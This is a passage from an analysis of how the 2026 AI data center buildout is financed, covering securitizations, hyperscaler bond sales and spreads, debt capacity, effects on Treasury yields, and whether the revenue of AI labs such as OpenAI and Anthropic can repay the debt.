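Senior noteholders still receive all their interest if rent falls by a fifth. This lets cautious investors, such as insurers, lend against buildings whose junior notes they would not buy.

Data center securitizations have two main types. A commercial mortgage-backed security (CMBS) is backed by a mortgage, often on a single building or campus. An asset-backed security (ABS) typically covers a larger group of data centers, and the owner can add buildings and sell more notes later. A CMBS usually leaves more of the principal to repay at the end, so its holders depend more on the building's value and the owner's ability to borrow again.

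Buyers of data center debt can rely on many tenants or on a few with very strong credit. DataBank sold $665 million of notes backed by 36 data centers with 1,750 customers. Compass Datacenters' deal included only six properties, leased mainly to hyperscalers, but it was the first hyperscale deal to earn a AAA rating from a major agency, Bisnow reported.

Some investors find data centers hard to value because they lack the long records of rents and sale prices that offices and hotels have. Their value also depends on power supply, cooling and the plans of a few large tenants, who often insist on keeping their names and lease terms secret. *数据中心热潮重塑美国商业地产债市* (智通财经, 2026, republished by 金融界) reports that the asset manager CWCapital is developing a new stress test for the sector, and that Axonic Capital keeps its holdings small because it can't tell who will want the buildings in 5, 10 or 20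 years.

Deal size is another limit. Callahan cites Barclays estimates that the average data center ABS raises about $600 million and the average CMBS $1.2 billion. Hut 8's bond for Beacon Point was three and a half times as large as the average CMBS. ABS issuers also made up half the borrowers on the rating agency S&P's data center list but raised only 26.4 percent of the $105.3 billion total, according to EconoTimes' *S&P Global Ratings Dashboard Tracks $105.3 Billion in Data Center Debt Issuance* (2026).

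In July, SEC staff concluded that many data center ABS fall outside the rules that make sponsors keep part of a deal and publish detailed information about it. The decision doesn't affect CMBS. Regulators introduced the requirement to keep part of a deal after the 2008 financial crisis so that sponsors would share in any losses. Without it, owners can free up more cash for new projects, but buyers lose some assurance.

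Sales in 2026 have been well below the pace in JPMorgan's June forecast. By the second half of August, companies had sold $11.6 billion of data center ABS and $4.9 billion of single-borrower CMBS, according to figures from the bank's securitization analysts in 杨宸's *摩根大通：AI债务发行激增，数据中心相关债券的利差持续走阔* (2026), an article for the news site 华尔街见闻. At that rate, the year's total would be about $26 billion, roughly the same as 2025, compared with an average of $60 billion a year in the June forecast.

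The strategists may expect most of the sales later, when more data centers are finished. But in November they forecast sales of only $25 billion to $35 billion for 2027, according to 东方财富网. If that forecast holds, companies would have to sell about $80 billion a year from 2028 to reach $300 billion by the end of 2030. Barclays projects a slower rise, from $61 billion of outstanding data center securities in 2026 to as much as $180 billion by the end of 2028.

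### Which market has to stretch most?

The table compares the June forecast with the size of each market. The estimate for leveraged finance is rough because it relies on Chase's 2025 observation that private credit was about as large as either the high-yield bond market or the leveraged loan market.

| Source of debt | Five-year forecast | Average per year | Market today | Forecast as share of market | Sales in 2025 |
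|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-grade bonds | $2.1 trillion | $420 billion | $11.5 trillion | 18% | $1.67 trillion |
| Alternative capital | $1.4 trillion | $280 billion | about $2 trillion (private credit) | about 70% | no comparable figure |
| Leveraged finance | $350 billion | $70 billion | $3 trillion to $4 trillion | about 10% | $473 billion (bonds only) |
| Structured products | $300 billion | $60 billion | $61 billion (data centers only) | about 490% | about $26 billion (data centers only) |

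Structured products look the most stretched only because the table compares them with existing data center deals, and the wider market is much larger. US companies sold $83.4 billion of ABS of all kinds in the first two months of 2026, according to SIFMA's *US Asset Backed Securities Statistics* (2026), and KBRA (2026) counted $76.7 billion of CMBS without government backing through July. At those rates, $60 billion a year would be a little under a tenth of combined sales.

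A shortfall in private credit would do more damage than one in structured products. If private lenders provided only half of what JPMorgan expects, companies would have to find $700 billion elsewhere, twice the bank's forecast for leveraged finance. The same percentage shortfall in structured products would leave a gap of $150 billion.

The four markets also share many of the same buyers and tenants, so their capacities don't simply add up. An insurer may own Meta's bonds, a security backed by Meta's rent and a stake in a private loan for another Meta site. Once it has as much exposure to Meta as it wants, it won't buy more through a new type of deal. QTS, a developer owned by Blackstone, has borrowed through ABS, CMBS, corporate bonds and loans, and reportedly needed $40 billion of capital in 2026, according to GlobalCapital's *Data center ABS may not be easy as first thought* (2026). Its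 tenants include Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, but investors in its securitizations have repeatedly said that having such tenants isn't reason enough to keep buying, according to GlobalCapital's *Rapid QTS data center deal both a warning and a sign of success* (2026).

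## How have bond markets coped with AI borrowing since June?

AI companies could still sell bonds in the second half of 2026, but they had to pay investors more. Hyperscalers borrowed more than the banks had forecast. By early November, high-grade AI bonds yielded 148 basis points more than Treasuries, almost twice the spread on the rest of the market. By December, about 60 percent of the bonds that hyperscalers had sold during the year had lost money for their buyers.

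### June to August: fewer orders and Oracle's downgrade

A company selling new bonds usually has to offer a slightly higher yield than its existing bonds pay. Bankers call the difference a concession, and it rises when bonds are hard to sell. Nvidia's concession in mid-June was 5 basis points, while Amazon's in early July was more than 20, according to BNY's *Hyperscaler issuance tests long-end UST demand* (2026).

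Amazon's sale caught investors by surprise. Orders for hyperscaler bonds averaged 3.5 to 4.5 times the amount on offer in the first half of the year, but Jackson and Liu found that the first surprise sale of the second half drew orders of only 1.4 times. They don't name the company, but the timing suggests it was Amazon. TwentyFour Asset Management's *How hyperscaler issuance is reshaping the Treasury curve* (2026) reports orders of 2.5 times the amount on offer for the 30-year part of Amazon's sale, the lowest of the four hyperscalers it compares. If both figures describe the same sale, demand for Amazon's shorter bonds was very weak.

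On 9 July, S&P cut Oracle's credit rating from BBB to BBB-, the lowest investment grade. Oracle had spent nearly $24 billion more than its operations brought in during the fiscal year that ended in May. S&P thought the gap could widen to $42 billion, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Oracle is one notch above junk after S&P downgrade*. The agency also raised its forecast of Oracle's annual capital spending from $60 billion to $95 billion by 2027, according to The Decoder's *S&P Global sees OpenAI as a "key credit risk" for Oracle*. OpenAI accounts for roughly half of Oracle's $638 billion of contracted revenue. If OpenAI failed, Oracle would have far more computing capacity than it could fill, whereas Amazon, Google and Microsoft could use some of theirs for their own services.

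Oracle's debt of $129.5 billion is about 4.3 times its annual EBITDA, according to Euronext (2026). About $117 billion of its bonds are in Bloomberg's main US corporate index, more than any other non-financial company except Amazon. If Oracle lost its investment-grade status, funds that track the index would have to sell those bonds, mostly to high-yield investors. In JPMorgan's June estimate, leveraged finance supplies $350 billion to AI companies over five years, and Oracle's existing bonds equal a third of that.

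That outcome didn't look imminent. S&P gave the new rating a stable outlook, according to PPC Land's *S&P cuts Oracle to BBB- as AI buildout widens cash deficit* (2026), and index providers generally look at more than one agency's rating. JPMorgan's credit strategists still recommended Oracle's bonds in August, according to 金融界's summary of a note by Erica Spear and colleagues, although the bonds' spreads were already close to high-yield levels.

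Spear's team calculated that investors had absorbed about $75 billion of additional bonds in June and July, and that spreads on some hyperscaler debt had widened by about 15 basis points. Spreads had narrowed a little by the time the note came out. When Alphabet sold bonds in early August, orders for its 30-year bonds reached 4.6 times the amount on offer, but it had to offer a concession of more than 20 basis points, as Amazon had. A company can usually attract more orders by paying more interest, so order books alone are weak evidence of demand.

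### September to December: record sales and falling share prices

By September, investors were treating AI bonds almost as a separate market. Spreads on AI companies' bonds were around 115 basis points, compared with 78 for high-grade bonds in general, according to KSL's *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt*, a Reuters story. That month the insurance broker Aon received $65 billion of orders for a $13.5 billion bond sale to fund an acquisition, which let it cut the spread on its 30-year bonds by 35 basis points during the sale. A month earlier, Alphabet had needed a large concession to sell its bonds, despite having a much higher credit rating than Aon.

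The fund managers in the story were worried because they didn't know how much more hyperscalers would borrow, or when, not because they expected defaults. If an investor buys a 30-year bond and the company unexpectedly sells another a few months later at a yield 0.2 percentage points higher, the first bond loses about 3 percent of its value, because buyers can earn more from the new one. Investors who expect this will either wait to buy or ask for a higher yield at the start.

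Government bond yields were rising too. By early October, the ten-year Treasury yield was above 5.3 percent, its highest since 2002, and even Meta had offered to pay more than 7 percent, according to The Straits Times' *AI borrowing binge rattles US markets* (2026). Companies still kept selling bonds, and late that month total corporate bond sales passed the record set during the pandemic, Ehsan (2026) reported in *AI Is Pushing Corporate Bond Sales to an All-Time Record*.

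Hyperscalers borrowed another $67 billion between late October and 5 November. This brought Goldman Sachs's count for the year to $296 billion, above its forecast of $250 billion, according to MarketWatch's *Data centers run on debt* (2026). Microsoft was among the borrowers. In August, JPMorgan had called it the biggest unknown in the forecast because it hadn't sold bonds since 2017.

Also on 5 November, the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq Composite lost more market value than on any previous day. Democrats had won control of Congress two days earlier, and investors worried that data center construction would slow. Share prices recovered some of the loss the next day. Slower construction could help existing bondholders, because companies would sell fewer new bonds to compete with theirs. Oliver Chambers, a portfolio manager at Clark Capital, expected the election to delay data centers but not reduce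 the number eventually built.

AI shares fell again on 4 December, when the Nasdaq closed a little below its level after the November drop, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens* (2026). Lower share prices make it more expensive for companies to raise money by selling shares instead of borrowing.

### Amazon's convertible bond

Between the two sell-offs, Amazon raised $13 billion outside the ordinary bond market. On 1 December, it sold convertible bonds that pay 0.75 percent interest and mature in January 2030, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Amazon prices $13 billion convertible bond sale*. Holders can exchange them for shares at about $341 each, 30 percent above that day's closing price. If every holder did so, Amazon would have to provide about 38 million shares.

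The interest is just under $100 million a year. Ordinary bonds at 5.5 percent, the low end of TwentyFour Asset Management's range for hyperscalers, would have cost Amazon $715 million a year. The convertible bonds therefore save it about $1.9 billion over their life. But Amazon is spending about $1.39 billion of the proceeds on contracts that limit dilution of its shareholders, which uses up almost three-quarters of the saving.

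Access to different buyers may have mattered more than the interest rate. Some funds specialize in convertible bonds because the bonds gain value when the issuer's share price rises, and these funds can buy them without needing room in a high-grade portfolio. Analysts expect AI companies to use convertible bonds and other markets more in 2027, according to 中财网's *AI巨头2027年大幅减发美债 债券投资者迎来重要转机* (2026).

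The sale doesn't necessarily add $13 billion to AI spending. Amazon said it might also use the money to repay debt or make acquisitions, according to Dow Jones' *Amazon Proposes $13 Billion Debt Offering* (2026).

### Why counts of AI borrowing differ

JPMorgan raised its forecast for hyperscaler bond sales in 2026 from $250 billion in June to $317 billion in August. By 5 November, Goldman had counted sales equal to 93 percent of the new forecast. 金融界's wording leaves it unclear whether the $317 billion includes about $85 billion of data center project bonds. If it does, JPMorgan expected only $232 billion from the hyperscalers themselves, and they had already sold more than that.

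Published totals for actual bond sales differ even more. Baynes (2026), a strategist at the fund manager Vanguard, counted $132 billion of US bonds from the five hyperscalers by the end of July. Cembalest (2026), in *Rear Window*, put the total at about $320 billion a month later.

| Count | Period in 2026 | Amount | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baynes | January to July | $132 billion | US bonds from five hyperscalers |
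| TwentyFour Asset Management | January to late summer | over $180 billion | Dollar bonds from five hyperscalers and SpaceX |
| Jackson and Liu | January to June | $194 billion | Bonds from five hyperscalers |
| Goldman Sachs, in MarketWatch | January to 5 November | $296 billion | Hyperscaler debt |
| Cembalest | January to August | about $320 billion | Five hyperscalers, Nvidia, and project companies whose leases they back |
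| The Straits Times | January to September | around $500 billion | The technology sector |

Currency probably explains most of the gap between Baynes's count and Jackson and Liu's. Aviva Investors' *Bond voyage* (2026) lists 5.9 billion Swiss francs and 23.5 billion euros of bonds from Alphabet and Amazon, and 5.5 billion pounds and 576.5 billion yen from Alphabet. These come to about $45 billion at rough exchange rates. The two companies also sold bonds in Canadian dollars, so a count of US bonds could easily omit more than $50 billion.

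Project companies account for much of the difference between Cembalest's and Goldman's totals at the top of the table. Without Nvidia's $25 billion, Cembalest's total is about $295 billion by the end of August. Goldman's was only $229 billion in late October, before the last $67 billion of sales. The remaining gap of $66 billion or more is probably mostly debt that project companies owe and hyperscalers support through their leases.

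JPMorgan's forecast is therefore comparable only with sales totals that use the same definition. Hyperscalers clearly borrowed more than the bank expected in June, because even Goldman's narrower total is already $46 billion above the $250 billion forecast. But comparing that forecast with the broader $500 billion total would greatly exaggerate the error.

### What an extra 70 basis points costs

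On 5 November, the spread on high-grade AI bonds was 71 basis points wider than the spread on other high-grade bonds. If hyperscalers and other highly rated companies paid that much extra on all $2.1 trillion of high-grade bonds in JPMorgan's June estimate, their interest bill would rise by about $15 billion a year.

The largest companies can afford $700 million, which is about 0.1 percent of the hyperscalers' operating cash flow for 2026. John Queen, a portfolio manager at Capital Group, doubted that companies expecting returns of 30 to 50 percent on AI would care about another 50 or 100 basis points, according to Chief Investment Officer's *How AI Debt Issuance Is Reshaping the Corporate Bond Market*. If he is right, higher spreads will do little to slow their borrowing.

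A project with one tenant has less room to absorb higher borrowing costs. The average rent at Hut 8's Beacon Point is about $170 million a year more than its estimated debt payments. If a developer paid 70 basis points more on a similar $4.25 billion bond, it would owe an extra $30 million a year at first, about a sixth of that margin.

Rising Treasury yields added more to the cost of new borrowing than wider spreads did. The ten-year yield rose by about one percentage point between the start of the year and early October, based on figures from Cembalest and The Straits Times. That adds about $1 billion a year to the interest on $100 billion of new ten-year debt. The rise did not affect the interest on fixed-rate bonds that companies had already sold.

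The 71 basis points aren't a pure measure of AI risk either. BofA took the reading on the day of the stock market's record loss, when investors may have been unusually nervous. AI companies also sell more long-term bonds than other companies do, and long-term bonds usually have wider spreads. But most hyperscalers have better credit ratings than the average high-grade borrower, which should make their spreads narrower. Queen said some bonds from companies rated AA or A were trading like BBB or BB bonds.

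Buyers of the year's hyperscaler bonds lost an average of 1.8 percent, including the interest they received, according to 中财网. Spreads on these bonds had widened by an average of 23 basis points. For a bond whose price falls 10 percent when its yield rises by one percentage point, that widening alone means a 2.3 percent loss. Higher Treasury yields reduced prices further, while interest payments offset some of the losses. Investors who hold the bonds to maturity will still get their full principal back unless the company defaults.

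### How much more can the hyperscalers borrow?

J.P. Morgan Asset Management's September estimate of about $1.5 trillion measures how much more debt the companies can carry, so it depends mainly on their profits. Quartz (2026) reports that most hyperscalers will have debt of 0.4 to 0.7 times annual earnings after their recent borrowing, compared with just under 3 times for the average US high-grade company. A company that earns $200 billion a year and owes $120 billion, or 0.6 times its earnings, could borrow nearly $480 billion more before reaching that average.

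Investors may limit how much of a company's debt they hold, however profitable the company is. An insurer with $100 billion of bonds, for example, might have a rule against putting more than 2 percent into any one company, so it could hold at most $2 billion of Alphabet's bonds. It might also limit its total for the AI industry, because a fall in demand for computing would hurt all the companies at once.

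JPMorgan's August estimate of $1.7 trillion comes closer to measuring this second limit, because it depends on when investors would start to worry about concentration. If the hyperscalers borrowed that much on top of the bonds they have already sold, their share of the high-grade market would rise from about 5 percent to about 17 percent, assuming nobody else's debt grew. That is more than the share all US banks had in October 2025.

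JPMorgan argued that spreads had widened because investors were pricing in faster borrowing, not because insurers had reached their limits, according to *Hyperscalers Have $1.7T Debt Capacity for AI*. But Loren Moran, a portfolio manager at Wellington Management, told Reuters in September that some institutions were close to their limits for individual companies once they included bonds from data center projects that those companies support. Both could be right if JPMorgan counted only the companies' own bonds.

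The distinction between price and capacity is also less clear than JPMorgan suggests. Investors ask for higher yields as their holdings grow and rarely stop buying at a fixed point, so spreads should widen as the market nears capacity.

MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) found that the price of credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults, had risen even more than bond spreads for most hyperscalers. Banks buy these swaps to stay within their limits for lending to one company, and the paper suggested that they might be running out of room to lend. Torsten Slok, chief economist at Apollo, concluded instead that investors were reassessing the hyperscalers' ability to repay, because the price of swaps on banks' own debt had stayed steady, *Chief Investment Officer* reported. If Slok is right, estimates of debt capacity based on today's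 profits may be too high.

### How concentrated is the bond market?

AI debt makes up either 5 or 14 percent of the high-grade market, depending on which companies are counted. The narrow definitions cover the hyperscalers and a few similar companies. The broad one also includes businesses such as electric utilities, which benefit from AI but would still have customers without it. Advisor Perspectives (2026) gives a figure between the two for all technology companies.

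| Definition | Date | Share of US high-grade market |
|---|---|---|
| Five hyperscalers and SpaceX (TwentyFour Asset Management) | Late summer 2026 | about 4.5% |
| Six hyperscalers (金融界) | September 2026 | about 5% |
| BofA's measure of AI exposure (MarketWatch) | October 2026 | 5.14% |
| All technology companies (Advisor Perspectives) | May 2026 | about 10% |
| 75 companies tied to AI (Bloomberg) | October 2025 | 14% |

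The narrow share is still small, but BofA's measure has risen from 2.73 percent at the start of 2025. It will probably keep rising, because hyperscalers account for a larger share of new bonds than of existing ones. They accounted for 2 percent of US high-grade bond sales in 2024, 6 percent in 2025 and 11 percent in the first seven months of 2026, according to Chief Investment Officer's *By the Numbers*.

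The hyperscalers make up a larger share of long-term bonds than of the market overall. TwentyFour Asset Management found that about 31 percent of their recent bonds mature in more than 26 years, compared with 13 percent of the market as a whole. If the same is true of all their bonds in the index, they make up roughly 11 percent of its longest bonds, and a pension fund that buys mainly 30-year debt has more than twice the exposure to them of an ordinary index fund.

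Savers often buy bonds to protect themselves against falling share prices. Baynes warned that this protection could weaken if AI companies dominated both markets, because disappointing AI profits would reduce the value of their shares and bonds together. Treasuries and bonds from companies with little connection to AI would still protect savers.

### Does AI debt make borrowing more expensive for others?

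In September, Cembalest estimated that long-term bonds sold by the hyperscalers and Nvidia equaled 50 percent of the US government's new long-term borrowing in 2026. Nine days later, Tiarsmith (2026), in *AI Companies' Debt Now Equals 68% of New Long-Term U.S. Treasury Borrowing*, attributed a figure of 68 percent to Cembalest. Earlier in the year, the Dallas Fed (2026) had estimated AI debt at about an eighth of government debt supply.

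All three estimates use "ten-year equivalents", which adjust for the greater risk of owning long-term bonds. When yields rise by 0.1 percentage points, a ten-year bond loses about 0.8 percent of its value and a 30-year bond about 1.5 percent, so $1 billion of 30-year bonds counts as about $1.9 billion of ten-year bonds. The same amount of five-year bonds counts as less than $0.6 billion. Cembalest could therefore convert only the long-term part of $320 billion of debt and still get $310 billion.

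Dividing each estimate of AI debt by its reported share gives the amount of government borrowing behind the comparison:

| Estimate | AI debt in ten-year equivalents | Share of government borrowing | Implied government borrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas Fed, forecast for 2026 | up to $360 billion | about one-eighth | about $2.9 trillion |
| Cembalest, January to August | $310 billion | 50% | $620 billion |
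| Tiarsmith, citing Cembalest | $303 billion | 68% | about $450 billion |

The estimates of AI debt are similar, so nearly all the disagreement comes from different measures of government borrowing. The Dallas Fed compared AI debt with all Treasury issuance, while Cembalest compared it with only new long-term borrowing. Neither Cembalest nor Tiarsmith explains the difference between 50 and 68 percent.

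Corporate debt can compete with Treasuries because some of the same investors buy both. A pension fund that puts $1 billion into Amazon's 30-year bonds has $1 billion less for Treasuries. Some buyers of corporate bonds also sell Treasuries to protect themselves against a rise in interest rates, which adds to the downward pressure on Treasury prices.

Private loans can have a similar effect even if their interest rates vary with the market. Borrowers often swap these variable payments for fixed ones, and someone else must then take on the long-term interest rate risk. One analyst estimated that such swaps added about $50 billion of ten-year equivalents in the fourth quarter of 2025 (BNN Bloomberg, 2026).

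Yardeni Research, an investment research firm, believes AI debt has pushed up Treasury yields. According to Axios' *Big Tech's borrowing binge gives Treasury bonds competition* (2026), the firm argued that heavy corporate borrowing would normally widen the gap between corporate and Treasury yields. The gap had hardly changed for companies in general, so Yardeni concluded that Treasury yields had risen instead. But the gap would also stay the same if inflation or government deficits pushed up all yields together.

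Other forces probably did more than AI borrowing to raise bond yields. PIMCO's *AI financing needs do not override cyclical drivers of yield* attributes the rise mainly to changing expectations about the Federal Reserve's interest rates. Inflation was high, partly because of the Iran war and energy prices. TwentyFour Asset Management also points to government deficits of well over 6 percent of GDP and to Japanese investors, who can now earn more at home. It concludes that hyperscaler debt adds to the pressure on long-term yields but isn't the main cause.

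The $310 billion of AI debt is also small compared with what investors already own. It equals about 5 percent of the roughly $5.8 trillion of Treasuries with more than ten years left to run. MSCI argued that the effect on yields may weaken further as AI spreads widen, because bonds that pay much more than Treasuries are less of a substitute for them.

The US government has tried to bring long-term yields down. On 19 August, the Treasury said it would increase its purchases of 10- to 30-year government bonds from $5 billion a month to at least $11 billion. By 1 September, the ten-year yield was slightly higher than before the announcement. An extra $6 billion a month is small compared with the government's or the hyperscalers' borrowing, so the yield's rise is weak evidence about how much AI debt affects yields.

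## Can AI revenue repay the debt, and who loses if it cannot?

AI revenue is still far too small to pay for the buildout. In autumn 2026, the two largest independent AI labs, OpenAI and Anthropic, had combined revenue of about $130 billion a year. A 10 percent return on JPMorgan's $5.5 trillion would require at least $700 billion in revenue a year, and probably about twice that. Revenue could reach those levels between 2030 and 2032 if it grows 50 percent a year. If it falls short, the hyperscalers can still repay their lenders from their other businesses, so their shareholders would take most of the loss. Lenders to neoclouds and single-tenant projects have much less protection.

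### The $650 billion test

In November 2025, JPMorgan's strategists calculated that AI investment through 2030 would need about $650 billion of revenue a year "into perpetuity" to earn a 10 percent return, Tom's Hardware reported. That equals about 0.58 percent of world GDP, or $34.72 a month from every iPhone user. The strategists expected companies and institutions to pay most of it, out of what they gain by using AI. In *How is AI being monetized?*, Aliaga (2026) thought the target might be feasible but called it "a high bar". If the investment rises from $5.1 trillion to $5.5 trillion, the target becomes about $700 billion a year.

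Press coverage doesn't give the profit margin or the asset lives behind the test, but the other numbers narrow them down. A 10 percent return on $5.1 trillion is $510 billion a year. That leaves $140 billion of the $650 billion in revenue for electricity, staff and other running costs, so owners would have to keep 78 cents of every dollar of revenue.

It also leaves almost nothing for new chips. If chips and hardware make up 55 percent of the total, they cost $2.8 trillion, and replacing them every eight years would cost $350 billion a year. The owners couldn't pay that and still earn 10 percent, even if running the data centers cost nothing. The strategists seem to have assumed that a data center, like land, can earn rent forever without wearing out.

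The table shows how the target changes if the assets wear out. It splits the $5.5 trillion into $3 trillion of chips and hardware and $2.5 trillion of buildings and power equipment that last 20 years. Running costs stay at 22 percent of revenue, and owners recover what they paid, plus 10 percent a year, over the life of each asset.

| How long the chips last | Cash needed per year, after running costs | Revenue needed per year |
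|---|---|---|
| Nothing ever wears out (JPMorgan's test, scaled up) | $550 billion | $700 billion |
| 8 years | $860 billion | $1.09 trillion |
| 5 years | $1.09 trillion | $1.38 trillion |
| 4 years | $1.24 trillion | $1.58 trillion |

Nvidia's chief executive expects chips to last seven to eight years, while most lenders assume four. With either lifespan, the chips' owners need more than $1 trillion a year.

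Amazon's actual cloud profits imply a similar figure. Its cloud business, AWS, made $17.8 billion of operating income on $46 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to *AWS Vs. Microsoft Azure Vs. Google Cloud Q3 Earnings Face-Off* (Haranas, 2026). That is a margin of 39 percent after depreciation. At the same margin, a $550 billion profit would require $1.4 trillion of revenue. AWS also sells a lot of ordinary cloud computing, so its margin on AI alone could be higher or lower.

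### What it would take to repay $4.1 trillion

Lenders need less than owners because they expect only their money back with interest. The table assumes an interest rate of 6 percent. Except in the first row, borrowers make equal annual payments that cover interest and principal.

| How companies repay the $4.1 trillion | Payment per year |
|---|---|
| Interest only | $246 billion |
| Over 15 years | $422 billion |
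| $2.1 trillion for buildings and power over 15 years, $2 trillion for chips over 5 | $691 billion |
| Over 5 years | $973 billion |

These figures overstate the payments because they count all the debt as outstanding at once. Companies will borrow the money over five years and repay some of it before they borrow the rest. Each percentage point of interest changes the first row by $41 billion.

The useful life of chips makes a much bigger difference. If chips earned money for as long as buildings do, companies could spread all the repayments over 15 years and pay $422 billion a year. At the $700 billion of annual revenue in JPMorgan's scaled-up test, they would have $550 billion left after running costs, which would be enough. But it wouldn't cover the $691 billion a year they would owe if they had to pay off the chips within five years. Some chip lenders would therefore depend on the borrower's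 other income even if revenue met the test.

A hyperscaler can avoid these high payments by selling long-term bonds, but then it keeps paying for chips after it has stopped using them. Suppose a company buys $1 billion of chips with a 30-year bond at 6 percent. It pays $60 million a year in interest, compared with $237 million a year if it repaid the money over five years. Every five years it replaces the chips and sells another $1 billion bond. When it buys its fourth set, in year 15, its interest reaches $240 million a year, slightly more than the payments under the five-year plan, and it owes $4 billion against one working set of chips.

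### AI labs' revenue and cloud growth

OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 50 percent more than in the second, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Anthropic's revenue grew by 47 percent to $17 billion, after growing by 144 percent the quarter before, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). The table adds figures from 凤凰网's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026) and the research firm Sacra.

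| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter | $10 billion | $17 billion |
| Annualized revenue | about $50 billion (end of September) | $80 billion (October) |
| Operating loss, third quarter | $10.9 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | −109% | 15% |

Anthropic's revenue includes everything customers pay for its models through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its share of some sales made through its partners. So the revenue gap between the two companies is smaller than it looks.

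OpenAI and Anthropic together have annualized revenue of about $130 billion, less than a fifth of $700 billion. If it grew by 50 percent a year, it would reach $700 billion around the end of 2030 and $1.4 trillion in 2032. That would be a sharp slowdown, because OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was about 2.6 times what it had been a year earlier, and Anthropic's was 12 times.

The labs' revenue is an imperfect measure of what data centers can earn, because labs spend some of it on staff and other costs, and many other companies rent computing directly. Cloud sales are closer to what the owners of the buildings and chips receive. Businesses spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter, 55 percent more than a year earlier, according to Synergy Research Group figures that Haranas quotes. At an annual rate, the increase is almost $240 billion, about a third of $700 billion.

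Some of that growth came from ordinary cloud computing. Adding the $240 billion to the labs' $130 billion would also count some revenue twice, because the labs pass much of their revenue on to cloud companies.

Matt Garman, who runs AWS, believes it can grow by more than 40 percent in both 2027 and 2028. Growth of 40 percent in both years would raise its annualized revenue from $184 billion to about $360 billion. Cloud profits are growing too, which matters more to lenders than sales do. Google Cloud's operating income tripled in a year to $11.1 billion.

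### How reliable is the backlog?

Cloud companies also have very large backlogs, which are sales they have signed but not yet delivered. Microsoft's was $677 billion in the autumn, up 73 percent in a year, according to Scott (2026). Oracle's had reached $664 billion by September, according to Moadel's *Oracle Surges 7% as AI Cloud Backlog Hits $664B* (2026). AWS was sold out into 2028, according to Second Order by TKN's *Hyperscalers Stack* (2026).

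Two customers account for most of the value of signed AI contracts. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026) puts OpenAI's share at $730 billion and Anthropic's at $672 billion, including optional amounts. Microsoft is the third-largest buyer, at $71 billion.

OpenAI and Anthropic can't pay for their spending commitments from their current revenue. Nolan reported that Anthropic has committed to spend $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. The contracts run for different periods, but if each lab spread its commitments evenly over eight years, Anthropic would pay $112 billion a year and OpenAI $91 billion. Anthropic's annualized revenue is $80 billion and OpenAI's is $50 billion. Both have to keep growing, raise money from investors or get out of some contracts.

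Anthropic is better able to pay than OpenAI. Its operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash over the first nine months of 2026, and at the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. OpenAI lost $10.9 billion from operations in three months. It had put off a stock market listing until 2027, and in November it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The first part of that round brought in $11 billion, about as much as OpenAI had lost in those three months.

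Until OpenAI makes a profit, its investors are in effect paying part of what it owes its suppliers. If they stopped, OpenAI would have to cut spending, and cloud companies would lose orders they had already borrowed money to fill.

Contract terms give suppliers only partial protection, because no contract can make a bankrupt customer pay in full. AIStockWire lists $442 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancelable, although Anthropic can end some of them if a supplier seriously breaches the terms. Most of OpenAI's contracts have no disclosed cancellation terms. A contract that Anthropic can't cancel is worth more to Google or Amazon, but it also adds to Anthropic's fixed costs and makes a fall in revenue more dangerous.

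Investors in the suppliers know how much depends on the labs. On 8 October, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was close to $50 billion, not the roughly $70 billion that had been circulating. CoreWeave's shares fell 8 percent that day and Oracle's 6 percent, according to *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). The higher figure came from investors who had adjusted OpenAI's revenue upward to make it comparable with Anthropic's, and others had taken it at face value, so the $20 billion difference wasn't lost business.

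Suppliers also fund some of their customers' spending. PIMCO warns that prepayments, guarantees and similar support can keep orders growing for a while without showing that people will pay for AI. Revenue from ordinary businesses and consumers is therefore better evidence of demand than backlog, even though the amounts are smaller.

### Will high costs slow adoption?

In the November 2025 note, JPMorgan's strategists wrote that their "biggest fear" was a repeat of the telecom boom, when revenue grew too slowly to justify further investment. AI revenue could also grow too slowly even if the technology works well, because companies may find it too expensive to use widely.

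JPMorgan itself told its employees in July 2026 to think more carefully about how they used AI, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Wants Employees to Go Easy on AI Usage* (2026). Capelouto (2026) reported in *AI costs are rising for organizations, reports warn* that by October the corporate debate had moved from whether AI works to whether companies can keep paying for it. Some companies are saving money by switching to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

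Lower prices have helped revenue so far. OpenAI cut its prices aggressively in 2026, and its revenue growth sped up. Between the second and third quarters, extra use added about $6 billion to Anthropic's revenue, while price cuts and discounts reduced it by about $600 million, for a net rise of $5.4 billion.

Borrowers owe a fixed number of dollars even if computing gets cheaper. If the price of AI halves in a year, customers have to use twice as much to keep revenue level and three times as much to raise it by half. Cheaper computing from new chips also limits what owners of old chips can charge. A lender with four years left on a chip loan needs usage to grow faster than prices fall for most of that time.

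Companies' budgets may be a tighter constraint. Roughly 60 percent of firms expect to increase their AI budgets significantly, according to Aliaga, but some of that money may come from other technology spending. Large companies spend about $1,000 to $3,500 per employee on software each year. Even at $3,500, AI revenue of $700 billion would equal the entire software budget for 200 million employees. Companies are unlikely to free up that much by canceling other software, so AI would also have to reduce their wage costs or bring in new sales.

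Ioannis Antonoglou, co-founder of the AI company Reflection AI, thinks businesses could need one or two decades to redesign their operations around AI (Mills, 2026, *Banks are pulling back as AI's massive debt pile disconnects from economic reality*). Shareholders might be willing to wait that long, but a five-year chip loan would come due well before then.

### When a hyperscaler overspends

Suppose a hyperscaler with $200 billion a year of operating cash flow borrows $100 billion at 6 percent for data centers that nobody uses. It owes $6 billion a year in interest, or 3 percent of its cash flow, so it can still pay its bondholders. Shareholders lose most of the $100 billion because the company has to repay it from profits that would otherwise have been theirs.

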